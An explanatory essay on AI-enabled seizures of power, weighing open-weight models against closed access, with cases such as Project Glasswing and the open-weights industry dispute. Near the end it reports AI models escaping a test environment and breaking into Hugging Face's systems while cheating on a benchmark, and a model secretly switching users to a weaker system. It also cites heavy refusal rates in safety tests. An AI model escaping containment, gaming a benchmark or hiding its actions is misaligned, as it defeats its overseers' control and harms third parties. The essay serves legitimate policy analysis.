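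The keyholders also have to understand what they are approving. The Department of Defense's two-person rule for access to nuclear weapons requires both people to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized action. Three officers who sign a long AI-written plan without time to read it provide little check on the officer who requested it.

Locking only some of an army's weapons can create a new danger. Davidson points out that a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10% of a country's automated forces if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A quorum rule could cause that paralysis. If plotters with ordinary rifles detained three of the five keyholders, the government's drones would stay locked. A state could require fewer signatures for defensive orders, but plotters would then have a reason to describe their attack as a defence.

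## Whether wide access to models makes a seizure of power harder

A head of state who lawfully controls the best AI could be more dangerous than a brigade with a downloaded copy. Such a leader might be able to abolish a quorum rule instead of having to evade it. If nobody else had a comparable model, the courts, the legislature and the press would have to resist with weaker tools. On this view, open weights protect a constitution more than they threaten it, because they give the leader's opponents capable models of their own.

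### What exclusive access would give a leader

Forethought treats exclusive access as one of three main dangers, alongside AI openly loyal to one leader and AI secretly loyal to one. It expects access to narrow for several reasons. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete. Developers use their models internally for months before selling them, and if AI speeds up AI research, those months could become an enormous lead. Inside a company or a government, a few senior people could demand unmonitored use of the strongest version, citing productivity or national security, and might also hide how good it is. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

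A military coup replaces a government abruptly, whereas in an executive coup an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with supporters and removes the checks on their power one at a time. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have recently looked weaker against executive ones, citing Hungary and Venezuela. Executive coups involve a lot of political manoeuvring, so a leader whose opponents lacked similar AI would have a big advantage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best system for himself. He uses it to help his party win landslides, pick out opponents to prosecute, and carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers.

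In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Davidson argued that equal access to models would make it easier for rival factions to block clever manoeuvres. For example, an opposition party with an equally good model could check a bill for traps before the vote.

But he is much less sure that a leader could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. He thinks the leader would mainly use that access to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government. Getting it there may depend more on political power than on brilliant advice, and the opposition might lose even if it saw exactly what was happening.

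### Sharing access without publishing weights

Forethought recommends sharing AI widely, but not in the same way for every ability:

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them, then more users |
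| AI research | Developers' employees and outside auditors |
| Political strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise company staff and boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Trusted outsiders should get the same access to models as the head of state and the company's executives. If they can't have a particular capability, they should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

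Wide access doesn't require a developer to publish weights, because a company can offer a model to everyone through an online service and keep the file. Davidson described a much narrower form of sharing to 80,000 Hours, in which the best strategy model would go to 100 employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. He said his argument supports having two or three leading AI projects instead of one, but not "open sourcing superhuman AI". Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought study with him, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that she also favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

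Davidson is more open to releasing weaker models. He thinks people who wanted to withhold GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were wrong, and that safety research might have gained a lot if OpenAI had published GPT-4. He would release a model by default when there is very little chance of an irreversible catastrophe, but go very slowly once there is even a small chance. He told AXRP that preventing open release might or might not become necessary, depending on how far ahead closed models are and how fast defences improve.

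A weakness of controlled sharing, compared with open weights, is that the host can cut people off. The US government quickly blocked Claude in some of its own offices, and a future leader planning a coup would have strong reason to press a company to cut off the opposition. A party with the weights on its own servers would keep its access even if the company gave in.

Governments could reduce this problem without publishing the weights. Davidson suggests that if several countries built a model together, each should store the weights, so that the United States could not seize them and shut the others out. Within one country, a constitution could likewise give the legislature and the highest court their own copies on their own machines. Each would then have to guard its copy against theft, and a dishonest custodian would have a copy without authorization controls. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel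 (2025) also argue in *Beyond the Binary* that governments should consider options other than fully open and fully closed models.

### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it chose about 50 organisations to receive the model so that they could repair their software first. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

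The restrictions drew an objection from a Washington foreign-policy institute. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that they gave a few companies and officials too much control over who could use powerful AI, and drew money and attention away from repairing weak software. Its account of June gives good grounds for concern:

- On 2 June, the White House ordered a new clearinghouse to coordinate government screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release.
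- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. When it suspected that a user was training another model to imitate Fable, it made the switch without telling them. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic made these switches visible too.
- On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the rule was so hard to apply.

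Fable 5 had been available for three days when it was withdrawn. The withdrawal wasn't permanent, since Anthropic had a newer version, Fable 5.1, by October. But an opposition party or allied government that relied on the model would have lost it overnight, perhaps when they needed it most. The Stimson Center notes that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which made it harder to tell safety measures from punishment.

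Glasswing itself looks better by Forethought's standards, because Anthropic gave a hacking model first to people who could repair important software, much as Forethought had advised. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the scheme was meant to protect software, not to balance political power. A court or a newspaper would have benefited from safer software without getting a model of its own.

The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It predicts that an open model would match Mythos within a year, and by November AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's practice networks. The restriction gave defenders roughly seven months before an open model caught up. They seem to have used the time well, though fixing a flaw on every machine often takes longer than finding it.

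### The companies take sides

The argument over open weights intensified in July, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it suspected of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models, but OpenAI and Google joined the letter over the weekend, while Anthropic did not sign.

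Financial interests explain some of this, though an argument that suits a company's interests can still be correct. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from closed models. Critics including David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

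On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which lists more than 100 founding partners. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It also warns that blanket restrictions could concentrate power in a few closed providers.

The alliance's best evidence is a single case, the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

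Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated in comments reported by The Next Web. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Because GLM-5.2 did not refuse these tasks, it is as useful to an attacker as to a defender who needs to act quickly.

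Anthropic did not sign the letter, but in a statement the company published, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having sought a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use open models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), he supports limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Such tests might still keep some weights unpublished if a government could act on a failed test.

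These companies were mostly arguing about cybersecurity, not coups, but a parliamentary investigator could have the same trouble as Hugging Face. To check whether a ministry had tampered with its AI, the investigator would ask questions that look like an attacker's, and a closed model might refuse to answer them.

### Equal models and unequal power

Even if everyone had the same model, a faction inside the army would still have weapons that outsiders, such as a newspaper, lacked. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that outsiders could not load their own AI onto military robots, because the government controls the hardware. Their AI could analyse and recommend, but it would have no legal authority to act. Its advice would help only if judges, officials or soldiers were still able and willing to act on it.

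Hardware is unequal too. Davidson pointed out to 80,000 Hours that some models give better answers when they use more computing power, so a wealthy user can get more out of the same system. If a government had 10,000 accelerators and a newspaper had 24, enough to run Kimi K3, the government could run over 400 times as many copies. The newspaper could rent more, but then its model would run on the hardware of a company the government might threaten.

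Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can move from sharing a model with a few institutions to publishing it, but not back. This is a good reason to delay publication when the dangers are unclear. It is a weaker reason if a leader is already taking over the courts, because a successful coup may be just as hard to reverse, and the new ruler could forbid publication.

The case for caution about releasing weights is strongest for biological weapons, since people can't patch their bodies as they patch software. Even so, a model that could help amateurs make such weapons might still be worth releasing. Suppose it raises the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed perhaps 30 million people, by 0.3 percentage points. That would kill an average of 90,000 people a year. But open weights also let outside researchers retrain a model and study its inner workings, which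 may help people keep control of far more powerful AI later. They also let the public see what AI can do, which would make it harder for a leader to hide an advantage. If losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people, lowering the chance of that by 1 in 90,000 would save about as many lives on average as a year of the model's availability would take.

Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 30% could easily believe that open weights reduce it by that much, but nobody knows how to measure the reduction. Much safety research uses small models, which developers could publish while holding back the largest ones. Companies could also give vetted researchers deeper access to closed models, which would provide much of the benefit without the danger. Even someone who accepts the argument might not want to campaign for release, because it could cause many deaths for an uncertain gain.

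The argument also fails as models improve. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, help experts design new diseases, or copy itself and keep running without human help, publishing its weights would add to the danger that the safety research was supposed to reduce.

### Two attempts to seize power

Suppose first that a president controls the country's best closed model and wants to stay in office illegally. The president has the supplier cut off the opposition's access, then uses the model to draft emergency laws and find weak points in the constitution. An open model adds almost nothing to the president's abilities, but court clerks can use one to read a 900-page emergency law overnight, and journalists can use one to trace who gains from it. An executive coup can take years, so their findings may reach voters and judges before it is complete.

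A brigade commander who wants to overthrow the government but has no access to the official model can download an open one to plan the operation, write announcements and look for flaws in military networks. The loyal part of the army gains little from open models because it already has a better one. Journalists and judges may have copies too, but they have little time to use them if the brigade reaches the parliament within hours.

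Open weights are worth most to whoever lacks the official system, so they help the president's opponents in one case and the plotters in the other. Some invented numbers show how these effects might add up. Suppose the president makes an attempt in 1% of years and the brigade in 2%, and that open models change each side's chance of success as follows:

| | Closed models only | Open models as well |
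|---|---|---|
| President's attempt succeeds | 40% | 35% |
| Brigade's attempt succeeds, strong locks on weapons and networks | 2% | 3% |
| Brigade's attempt succeeds, weak locks | 4% | 8% |
| Yearly risk of a successful coup, strong locks | 0.44% | 0.41% |
| Yearly risk of a successful coup, weak locks | 0.48% | 0.51% |

With strong locks, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.44% without open models and 0.01 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.41% with them. With weak locks, open models raise the risk. Different guesses could reverse either result, but it makes sense that a country that guards its weapons and networks well loses less by letting people have open models.

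The calculation also leaves out how open models affect the number of attempts. A president might be less tempted to attempt a coup if the opposition were well equipped, but officers who could never have planned one by themselves might be more willing to attempt one with a model's help.

### What evidence would help

A country's history can help show whether an attempt to seize power by its president or by a brigade is the greater danger. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups have become less common, while concern about leaders who dismantle democracy from within has grown. The president's attempt is probably the greater danger in a country with a loyal army and a head of state who ignores court rulings, but the brigade's may be greater where colonels have seized power twice in twenty years.

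It would also help to know whether courts, legislatures and newsrooms run open models. If they rely on closed services, open weights will not protect them much in a crisis, because they would have to find servers and technicians after a leader seizing power had cut off those services. A legislature could test this by switching off its commercial AI for a week and seeing whether its staff could manage with models on its own machines.

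Researchers could study the effects more directly with war games. One set of games would pit officials playing an overreaching president against a team of lawyers and journalists, and another would pit officers playing a rogue brigade against loyal commanders. In half the games in each set, the side without the official system could use open models. The researchers could compare how much the models helped the lawyers and journalists with how much they helped the brigade. They would need to repeat the games whenever models improved. They would also need to test the locks separately on real equipment, because players can only guess whether the locks would hold.
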